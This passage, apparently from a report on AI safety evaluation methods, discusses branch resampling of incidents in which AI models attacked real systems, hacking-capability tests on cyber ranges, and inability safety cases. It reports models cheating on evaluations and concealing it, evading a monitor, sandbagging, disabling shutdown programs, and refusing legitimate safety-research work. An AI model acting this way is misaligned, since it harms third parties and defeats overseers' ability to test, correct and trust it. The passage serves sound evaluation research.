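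This design answers a different question from Anthropic's. At the levels between zero and 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues averaged over random selections of edits, so they can say how much evidence the model ignored but not which piece would have mattered most. The version with no edits also differed from the original summary, which had called real people "personas", because they replaced such words before starting any experiment. For Mythos 5, this shows that the attack didn't depend on the misleading words, at least from that point on. For models that attacked less often, we can't tell how much those words would have raised the attack rate, because the original wording wasn't tested.

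The two investigations seem to conflict, since one plain statement in a tool output always diverted Mythos 5 in Anthropic's incident, while 16 edits never stopped it in AISI's. Where the information appeared probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the output the model had just read, while AISI's edits were spread through a long summary whose plan still listed further steps of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparation for an attack as continuing it, whereas Anthropic's zero referred to a single route. The incidents differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as placing the same sentence in both positions in one transcript.

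### What a branch inherits

Every continuation starts with a history of misbehaviour that the investigator did not redraw. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour in its branches may come from the model carrying on with what the transcript already contained. The probability of the original harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(reaching the branch point) × P(harm from there on)

Branch resampling estimates only the second factor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's test, or 21 percent, whereas it attacked in all 25 resampled continuations. A conditional rate can therefore far exceed the rate for whole runs. Estimating how often the incident would recur requires starting runs from the beginning, as Anthropic later did in simulated scenarios.

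The simulated tool replies are another weakness, because the model may notice that they are model-generated. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9 percent of AISI's continuations. GPT-6 Astra did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis of the incident. A model may attack more freely if it correctly believes its targets are simulated, or behave better if it suspects an alignment test. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but its reasoning mentioned possible alignment tests more often than that of earlier Anthropic models, so the improvement may be partly due to evaluation awareness.

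The graders in both investigations were mostly language models, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. The earlier correction for grading errors supports this. If a grader catches 90 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless continuations, a true difference of 50 percentage points appears as 44. As long as the grader's error rates are the same in both conditions, they shrink a real difference but don't create a false one.

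The argument fails if the edit also influences the grader, and a related experiment suggests that it could. Anthropic's monitor, misled by Mythos 5's written reasoning, flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the incident. It flagged about 50 percent when the company removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs. Similarly, an edit that makes a model write "this is real" more often could make a grader stricter even if the model's actions stayed the same. Graders should therefore see only the actions whenever the outcome can be judged from them alone. In AISI's experiments, Claude Opus 5 simulated the tool replies, classified the results, and was one of the models under test, so its errors could be related across all three roles.

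Rates also depend on what the grader counts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, which looked at a single turn, Mythos 5 went ahead at action 67 about 77 percent of the time. In another, which looked at five turns, it took actions outside its test environment about 45 percent of the time. The two graders evidently used different definitions, so each figure should be reported with its definition.

Investigators can also give one model's transcript to another model, to see whether a newer version would have done the same. Anthropic did this with nine models. At the decision point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 itself declined about 23 percent of the time. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. The model being tested has to continue from actions that another model took and that it might never have taken itself.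 It may treat them as its own earlier decisions, or detect that the style is not its own. Anthropic cautions that such tests do not reliably show how likely the newer models are to misbehave on their own.

### What a causal claim about one event can bear

A careful finding from branch resampling specifies the model, the branch point, the change, the outcome and the two rates. For Opus 4.7, the finding would be that in restarts from the moment when the model found the real site, a banner refusing access lowered the rate of action against the site from 69 to 23 percent. By the earlier formula, the banner would have prevented the original attack with a probability of at least two-thirds, subject to sampling error and flaws in the simulation. Reading the transcript alone could not have supported such a strong claim about a single event.

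It does not make the missing banner the only cause of the attack, because several changes can each prevent the same event, and their effects need not add up to 100 percent. For example, the research model's attack depended on both its misreading of the internet and the lack of a permitted way to give up, so removing either one could have prevented it. Which cause a report should list first depends on what its reader can change. Test designers can add a way to give up, a company can put the task's limits where the model will read them last, and a developer can retrain the model.

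Developers can't learn from branch resampling what to change in training, because every continuation uses the same weights. Anthropic looked through its training data and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It then resumed training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. This is the training counterpart of changing one piece of evidence in a transcript. In simulated tests, the retrained version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But each version came from one training run, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap.

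## Dangerous-capability evaluation: showing that a model can or cannot do something

The Claude incidents proved that the models could break into real organizations' systems, and nobody had to repeat an attack to establish that. Dangerous-capability evaluations look for such abilities in simulations, before a model has harmed anyone. One genuine success in an evaluation is likewise enough to show that a model can do a task, and further runs only measure how reliably it does so. A failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task unless the testers can argue that they drew out its full capability.

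### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

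The seven failures don't weaken the claim that Mythos Preview can take over this network, but they show that AISI could easily have missed this capability. If the true success rate is 30 percent, the chance of no success in n attempts is 0.7ⁿ, which is 17 percent for five attempts and 3 percent for ten. AISI typically makes five attempts at each of its harder single tasks. The true rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 60 percent. At 11 percent, all ten attempts would have failed almost a third of the time.

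AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Later models did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The difference could easily be due to chance. By December, AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11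 because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start. More successes with the same error would raise that lower bound without showing whether the model needed the head start. A single success after AISI corrected the error would show that it didn't.

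### Checking the product instead of repeating the run

For some tasks, testers can verify a success without looking at how the model achieved it. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can confirm every step. The proof remains valid even if the model fails to find it in the next 1,000 runs. Testers can also run a program the model wrote on inputs it never saw, or try its attack program on a fresh copy of the target.

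Hacking tests often use a flag, a random string that the testers hide in the target system. In these capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break in and report the string. A flag of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that reports the right one didn't guess it.

A correct flag, however, doesn't show how the model got it. A valid proof of a previously unsolved problem is hard to explain unless the model found it, but a model can obtain a flag without breaking into the target, so the testers also need the transcript.

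### False successes

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some hacking tests without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

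These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI considers them lower limits because the language model it used to find the attempts may have missed some. Staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but it cannot know about cheating that nobody noticed. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcript, because models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

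Other testers have found the same problem. NIST searched old transcripts from agent benchmarks and confirmed cases in which models had found existing solutions or exploited the grader. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

False successes distort a claim that a model can do something much more than they distort an average score. Suppose a model can't solve a task but gets the flag by cheating, unnoticed, in 1 percent of runs. Its measured success rate will be about one percentage point too high. But 100 runs have a 63 percent chance of including at least one false success, and one is enough for testers to report an ability that the model lacks. Running more attempts raises the chance of seeing at least one false success as well as at least one real one, so testers who run thousands of attempts have to examine each success more carefully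 than testers who run ten.

An impossible task can serve as a control, because any apparent success on it must be false. A misconfiguration once made an AISI task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. If it had succeeded, the flag would have provided no evidence about the original task, but the break-in would have been good evidence of a different dangerous ability.

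### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If testers have made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. For Mythos Preview's first ten attempts at The Last Ones, n is 10 and c is 3. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent.

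The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is correct when p is the true success rate, but it gives too low an answer on average when p is estimated from runs. With the measured rate of 30 percent, it gives 83 percent. The two methods converge as the number of runs grows. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, with 50 successes in 200 attempts, pass@10 is 94.8 percent by the standard estimate and 94.4 percent by the simpler formula.

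The standard estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is unreliable when the sample is small. If the model makes only k attempts, the estimate is always either 0 or 100 percent, so ten attempts give almost no information about pass@10. The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the second.

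Pass@k measures what an attacker gains only if the attacker can recognize a success. Someone trying to enter a network will know when an attempt has worked, but someone with ten recipes for a toxin may have no safe way to tell which one is right. In that case, pass@10 overstates the danger.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as able to do a task only if it solves the task in at least two attempts, to exclude lucky results. This rule is reasonable for comparing models but too strict for a safety test. A model with a 30 percent success rate would have only a 47 percent chance of meeting it in five attempts. Thoroughly checking a single success protects against errors without discarding real evidence of danger.

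### What a failure may mean instead

When a model fails, testers have to consider explanations other than a lack of ability. They can test most of these explanations by changing the setting.

| What to vary | What the failure may mean | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The run ended before the model finished | Raise the budget until more tokens bring no more successes |
| Scaffold | The model lost track of its earlier work | Try software adapted to that model |
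| Tools | A tool was missing or broken | Repair it, and supply whatever an attacker would have |
| Prompting | The model refused or misunderstood | Disable safeguards, and improve the prompt on practice tasks |
| Fine-tuning | The model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it | Train it further on solved examples |
| Number of attempts | The model was unlucky | Draw more runs |
| Incentives | The model underperformed on purpose | Train it to succeed, and look for a sudden improvement |

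Transcripts can show which of these to try first. AISI staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use, neither of which shows that a model lacks the ability to do the task.

A model can also fail before it reaches the part of a task that matters. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result was only weak evidence about whether it could attack the industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. The earlier version may have lacked the ability, but AISI could have learned more by starting some runs inside the industrial section.

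### Larger token budgets

The token budget is the easiest condition to change and has produced the clearest evidence. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In a hypothetical example, AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

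AISI also measures ability by time horizon. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the strongest models' horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. The tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

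McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, using the same prompts and simple scaffold. The last column below divides each gain by the budget increase, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
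|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, rose only slightly with extra tokens, but the token budget rose by only a third. Relative to that increase, they improved almost as fast as scores on FrontierMath, whose figure is based on just 12 problems. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, did level off, at least with this scaffold. METR (2026) suggests that the score alone is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if extra spending helps a lot.

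McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each model was still improving when it reached the limit. They compared its success rate y at the full budget with its rate at half the budget:

g = [y(full) − y(half)] / log₁₀ 2

A model counted as still improving if g, the gain in its score, was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget. All ten models tested on AISI's 71 hacking tasks met that threshold at 50 million tokens. The threshold is low, because with five attempts per task, two successes across the whole set in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. But even one late success shows that half the budget was too small for that attempt. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

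A flat curve is harder to interpret because the model may have reached its limit or hit a restriction that the testers forgot about, such as a cap on turns. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any run in which the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. On three of their five benchmarks, at least 92 percent of the unsolved runs ended this way rather than by running out of tokens. More tokens would not have helped those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a different approach might have.

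### Long attempts, many attempts and better scaffolds

Testers can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. On The Last Ones, a single attempt with 100 million tokens may succeed, but ten attempts with 10 million each would all have failed, because no model finished with fewer than 30 million. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, splitting the tokens across ten attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, where questions are short, from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, it raised the average by only three points, and three of the newest models did worse. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs both long attempts and repeated ones.

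A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 9 points when it got no feedback and 25 when the testers told it whether each answer was right. An attacker who can try out a program on a copy of the target gets similar feedback, so a test without feedback would understate what that attacker could do. But if someone can't check the model's answers, a test with perfect feedback would overstate what they could do.

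A model's score also depends on the scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that a scaffold built for a particular test can change the score substantially. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a reasoning test with a standard scaffold and 100 percent with one adapted to the test. Someone who had used only the standard scaffold could mistake the missing 30 points for a limit of the model.

Testing models in a common set-up is fairer for comparing them, and adapting the set-up to each model is better for finding out what it can do, so both scores would be useful. The adapted score would mislead only if the set-up supplied part of the solution. To guard against that, testers should improve prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and measure ability on another. Otherwise, each round of improvement can add hints about the answers to the prompt.

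AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 to make its risk assessments better calibrated. More recently, it has tested models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reported how the range of tasks they can complete and their reliability change with the budget. AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, above which more tokens don't enable a model to complete new tasks. Testers who stop below that budget have no basis for claiming that a model can't do a task.

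### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers who improve the set-up are assuming that the model is trying. It might instead sandbag, meaning do badly on purpose, for example because a high score could lead its developer to restrict it. Repeating the test doesn't help, since a model that hides an ability in one run can hide it in 1,000 runs, and the consistently low scores will look like strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

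The main remedy is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on examples of the task with correct solutions. This changes the weights to make the demonstrated answers more likely, whatever caused the earlier failures. A model that improves suddenly after a few examples probably had most of the ability already. If it improves slowly or not at all, it is less likely to have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

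*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways that training a model on examples can fail to reveal an ability. The examples may show a method that doesn't suit the model, when the model could succeed in a way the testers never thought of. The model may also learn the examples without applying them to new tasks. If the model does suddenly improve, the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. For a claim about misuse, that distinction matters little if attackers could do the same training.

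Goemans and colleagues considered models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging at the time they wrote. That is less reassuring in 2026, because a model would need to notice that it is being tested to underperform selectively, and recent models often do notice. In December 2025, AISI described testing ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game. Outside testers without access to the weights are poorly placed to rule out sandbagging, because they usually can't fine-tune a model freely.

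### The inability argument

Developers use negative results in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest kind for AI is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans and colleagues set out a five-stage inability argument for hacking.

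1. Divide the overall risk into particular threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Test the easiest threats first, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
2. Replace each threat with tasks that testers can run, such as capture-the-flag tasks, and show that failure on them implies failure in reality.
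3. Set a pass mark from human performance. Here, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Test the model in each way the attacker might use it, as an adviser to a person or as an agent working on its own.
5. Show that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains the low scores.

How much elicitation the last stage needs depends on the attacker. A claim about amateurs may need only modest elicitation, while a claim about governments needs the best known prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. For the latter, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the set-up until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little gain. Even then, a government may have private records of security flaws that make better training data than any the testers have.

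Any stage of the argument can fail. For example, a developer under pressure to release a model may choose tasks the model does badly on, and people in an experiment may try less hard than real criminals. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false but suggest that developers could attach probabilities. If each of the five stages had a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole argument would have a 77 percent chance of holding.

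The inability argument no longer works for the strongest models when the harm is hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy without any human help, so its developer can hardly claim that it is unable to help an amateur break into a network. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards for the test, so the developer can still argue that the safeguards prevent misuse of the public version, but that claim needs different tests. Developers can still use the inability argument for weaker models and for other kinds of harm.

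### Limits and expiry dates

No finite number of failures can prove that a model is unable to do something, because the next attempt might succeed or someone might invent a better scaffold. This limit applies to every inability argument, but a safety decision seldom needs such a strong claim. It is usually enough that a certain kind of attacker, with certain resources, is unlikely to succeed before a certain date.

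Money is a convenient limit. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI found that its hacking runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The cost per success tends to be high at very small budgets, where almost every attempt fails, then falls, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Testers estimating what an attack would cost should use the lowest point on that curve.

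If no attempt succeeds, the rule of three still gives a limit. Suppose testers make n attempts at a cost of c each, all without success. With 95 percent confidence, the success rate is below 3/n. An attacker with a budget of B can afford B/c attempts, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is at most

(B/c) × (3/n) = 3B/(nc)

The testers spent nc in total. To show that the attacker's chance of success is below 5 percent, they have to spend 60 times the attacker's budget. For an attacker with $1,000, that means 6,000 failed attempts at $10 each, or $60,000. For one with $10 million, it means $600 million, which no tester is likely to have. The calculation assumes that the attacker uses the same set-up as the testers.

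To assess the risk from well-funded attackers, testers need to learn more from each run than whether it succeeded. They can record how far the model gets. A model that never passes step 3 of The Last Ones is much further from succeeding than one that often reaches step 31, although both have a success rate of zero. Testers can also help the model by giving it hints or starting it halfway through. If it still fails with more help than any attacker could provide, they can make a stronger claim without running the whole attack thousands of times.

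The expiry date is necessary because the cost of an attack falls even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the tests show that a success costs at least $10,000, and token prices then halve every six months. After a year the minimum is $2,500, even if nobody improves the scaffold. A model with new weights needs a new test, even if it keeps its old name. The version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower was a later checkpoint of the same model, and AISI reported its success only about a month after the earlier version's failure.

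A developer should also say what would make the claim expire early, such as a much better scaffold or a new kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues call for procedures to revise the safety case when circumstances change and to take the model offline quickly if the argument fails. A developer that has published the weights can't take the model offline, because other people already have copies. Its claim has to hold for whatever scaffolds people later use with those copies and whatever prices they later pay.

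## Alignment assessment: showing how a model tends to behave

A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether it would do so unasked. Alignment assessment tries to find out whether it would. Its claims are about dispositions, meaning tendencies that appear whenever the circumstances are right. The claim that the file-server agent respects prohibitions is a prediction about every customer's server, including servers and tasks that no tester has tried. More runs of the disk-space test would add almost no support for that prediction. Claims about dispositions therefore depend on robustness more than other safety claims do.

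### From a test result to a disposition

The same behaviour can have several explanations, each predicting different behaviour in other situations. Suppose the agent deletes the backups in 6 percent of runs. It may give prohibitions too little weight when time is short, which would cause trouble for customers who set deadlines. It may overlook prohibitions in long prompts, which would cause trouble for customers who write them. Or it may think the files are props in a test, which would cause trouble for hardly anyone with real files. A tester can distinguish these explanations in four steps.

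1. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts in a setting nobody has tried.
2. Change a feature for which the rivals predict different results. Moving the prohibition to the last line of the prompt should help if the agent overlooks it, but not if the deadline outweighs it.
3. Draw many scenarios from a range described in advance, and vary details that should not matter, such as names and dates.
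4. Report the rate for each kind of setting as well as the average.

The last step lets readers adjust the result to their own circumstances. If r_s is the rate in setting s and w_s is the share of a customer's tasks that resemble it, the customer's overall rate is

Σ w_s r_s

Suppose an agent deletes the folder in 30 percent of runs with a deadline and never without one. In a test where a fifth of the scenarios have deadlines, its average deletion rate is 6 percent. A customer who sets deadlines for half of all tasks would see the agent delete the folder in 15 percent of them, but can't work that out from the average.

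### Why models resisted being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models disabled or rewrote the shutdown program and continued with the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later version with 13 models, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time.

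Such high rates are easy to replicate, but replication doesn't explain them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had been told to finish the problems but not whether a shutdown took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, and as resistance otherwise. The model complied in 7 percent of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84 percent when the prompt told it to allow one. When the prompt also said that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. With the same prompt, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

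The two groups' experiments bear on four explanations.

| Explanation | Change that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model tries to survive | Say that the shutdown is permanent | Resistance rose in Palisade's tests, but stayed at zero in DeepMind's, where the prompt also gave shutdown priority |
| The model tries to finish its task | Order the shutdown after the task is done | All three models in DeepMind's tests complied every time |
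| The model can't tell which order comes first | Say that shutdown has priority | Resistance disappeared in DeepMind's tests and fell in Palisade's, though not always to zero |
| The model takes the warning for a puzzle | Make the situation more realistic | A model controlling a physical robot still sometimes resisted |

Palisade's follow-up used increasingly explicit instructions. Codex-mini, a small OpenAI model, still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. In the later experiments that Thorstad describes, an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2 percent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts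 they had written themselves, so the wording probably explains much of the disagreement.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a different task, in which a model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. The model sometimes acted to prevent shutdown after seeing a person press the robot's shutdown button. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. The finding therefore extends beyond mathematics problems, but the model had an unfinished task here too, so the experiment can't distinguish a tendency to preserve itself from a tendency to complete its task.

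Both groups now attribute most of the resistance to the model persisting with its task, and Palisade had offered survival only as one hypothesis. They differ over how worrying that is. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad examines, continuing to operate helps with almost any goal, so an agent may resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. On this view, a model that disables an off switch to finish some arithmetic is an example of this danger. Rajamanoharan and Nanda instead see a risk of accidents, because a developer who can remove the behaviour with one clear instruction still controls the model's goals.

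Thorstad thinks the experiments give little support to fears of catastrophe. They used a single mathematics task with nothing important at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to generalize from high rates. But the reassuring result under clear instructions is also limited to its setting, since users may not think to say that shutdown comes first. The evidence supports the narrower claim that several models often disabled a shutdown program when their task was unfinished and their instructions did not clearly say which order had priority.

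### How a search for misbehaviour can mislead

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares this field with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It criticizes the field for relying on anecdotes and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a large AISI study of what makes models act against people's wishes, tried to meet these objections.

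They first had to find some misbehaviour. Their early tests typically produced none, so they altered the tests until some appeared, as other researchers do. This risks circular analysis, in which researchers choose a setting because it gave a striking result and then use that result to explain the behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. A researcher writes 50 scenarios that contain a threat, runs each 20 times, and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one scenario will show a rate of 10 percent or more. When the researcher then removes the threat and reruns that scenario, the rate will probably fall towards 2 percent, and the threat will appear to have caused the misbehaviour.

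Drawing fresh runs of both versions removes this element of luck, but the researcher may also have tuned the other details to work with the threat, so that removing almost anything would reduce the effect. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each alteration on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models, and kept those that raised the average. They acknowledge that the finished tests are still unusually good at producing misbehaviour. Researchers should also report how many set-ups they tried, because a behaviour that first appears in the second set-up is probably more common than one that first appears in the two-hundredth.

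### Twelve features in 628,653 runs

The finished study covers 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can hide a security alert about an AI system. Each run combined 12 features at random. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent deciding how to reach a goal. These included a conflict between the agent's goal and people's goals, a threat of replacement, and human review of the agent's actions. The other six included general instructions, irrelevant text and the date.

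Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the probability p of misbehaviour with a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is the baseline for a model in a particular workplace, and c_i is the effect of feature F_i. The effects act on the odds, p/(1 − p), because a rise from 1 to 5 percent is more important than a rise from 50 to 54 percent. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 33 percent to about 50 percent.

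They concentrated on these effects rather than on absolute rates because changes help distinguish between explanations. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may be preserving itself, or it may respond to any scenario that researchers have carefully designed to provoke it. If threats consistently increase misbehaviour across many scenarios, that is evidence for self-preservation.

Giving the model a goal, and making that goal conflict with people's goals, had some of the largest effects on misbehaviour. Of the clear effects these two features had in particular models and workplaces, 92 percent were increases. Explicit instructions against unwanted actions also made a large difference. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, although the scenarios mentioned the likely outcome less prominently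 than the conflicts, so the models may have missed it.

To compare the two groups of features, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the fit. If A is the improvement from the strategic features alone, B from the others alone, and C from all 12, the strategic share is

[A + (C − B)] / 2C

This share is the average of what the strategic features add when they enter the statistical model first and when they enter last. It was between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 AI models with enough data, and did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that its implications for risk are unclear, because no theory predicts what share a dangerous model would have.

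More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, and recent Claude models reacted most. Much of this effect came from one workplace scenario, in which the user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often held it back and asked the user to clarify. The grader counted this as misbehaviour, though a cautious human assistant might do the same. A large effect that holds over thousands of runs can therefore have an innocent explanation, and testers have to read some of the transcripts to find it.

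### Looking for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined a more specific disposition, the tendency to sabotage AI safety research. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 as research assistants inside a fictional AI company. The tests used a modified version of Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a second model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the assistant's tool calls. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the assistant was helping to change itself or another model, and whether it worked alone.

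No model committed any confirmed sabotage. The automated grader flagged a few runs, but people read a sample of the flagged runs and judged every one a false alarm. Without real sabotage to test the grader on, Souly and colleagues could not measure how much it would miss. They also point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Souly and colleagues did find frequent refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5. The models seem to have been objecting mainly to the kind of research, rather than protecting themselves. The overall refusal rate stayed about the same when the research concerned a different model, but it fell sharply when the purpose changed from, say, reducing a model's self-preservation to improving its mathematics. An accidental observation outside the simulation supports this finding, since Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format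 the scenario descriptions for the report.

### One hundred scenarios and a reconstruction

After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's July 2026 test, two groups investigated whether the attack was a one-off. In one investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises written by an automated pipeline. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and graders recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

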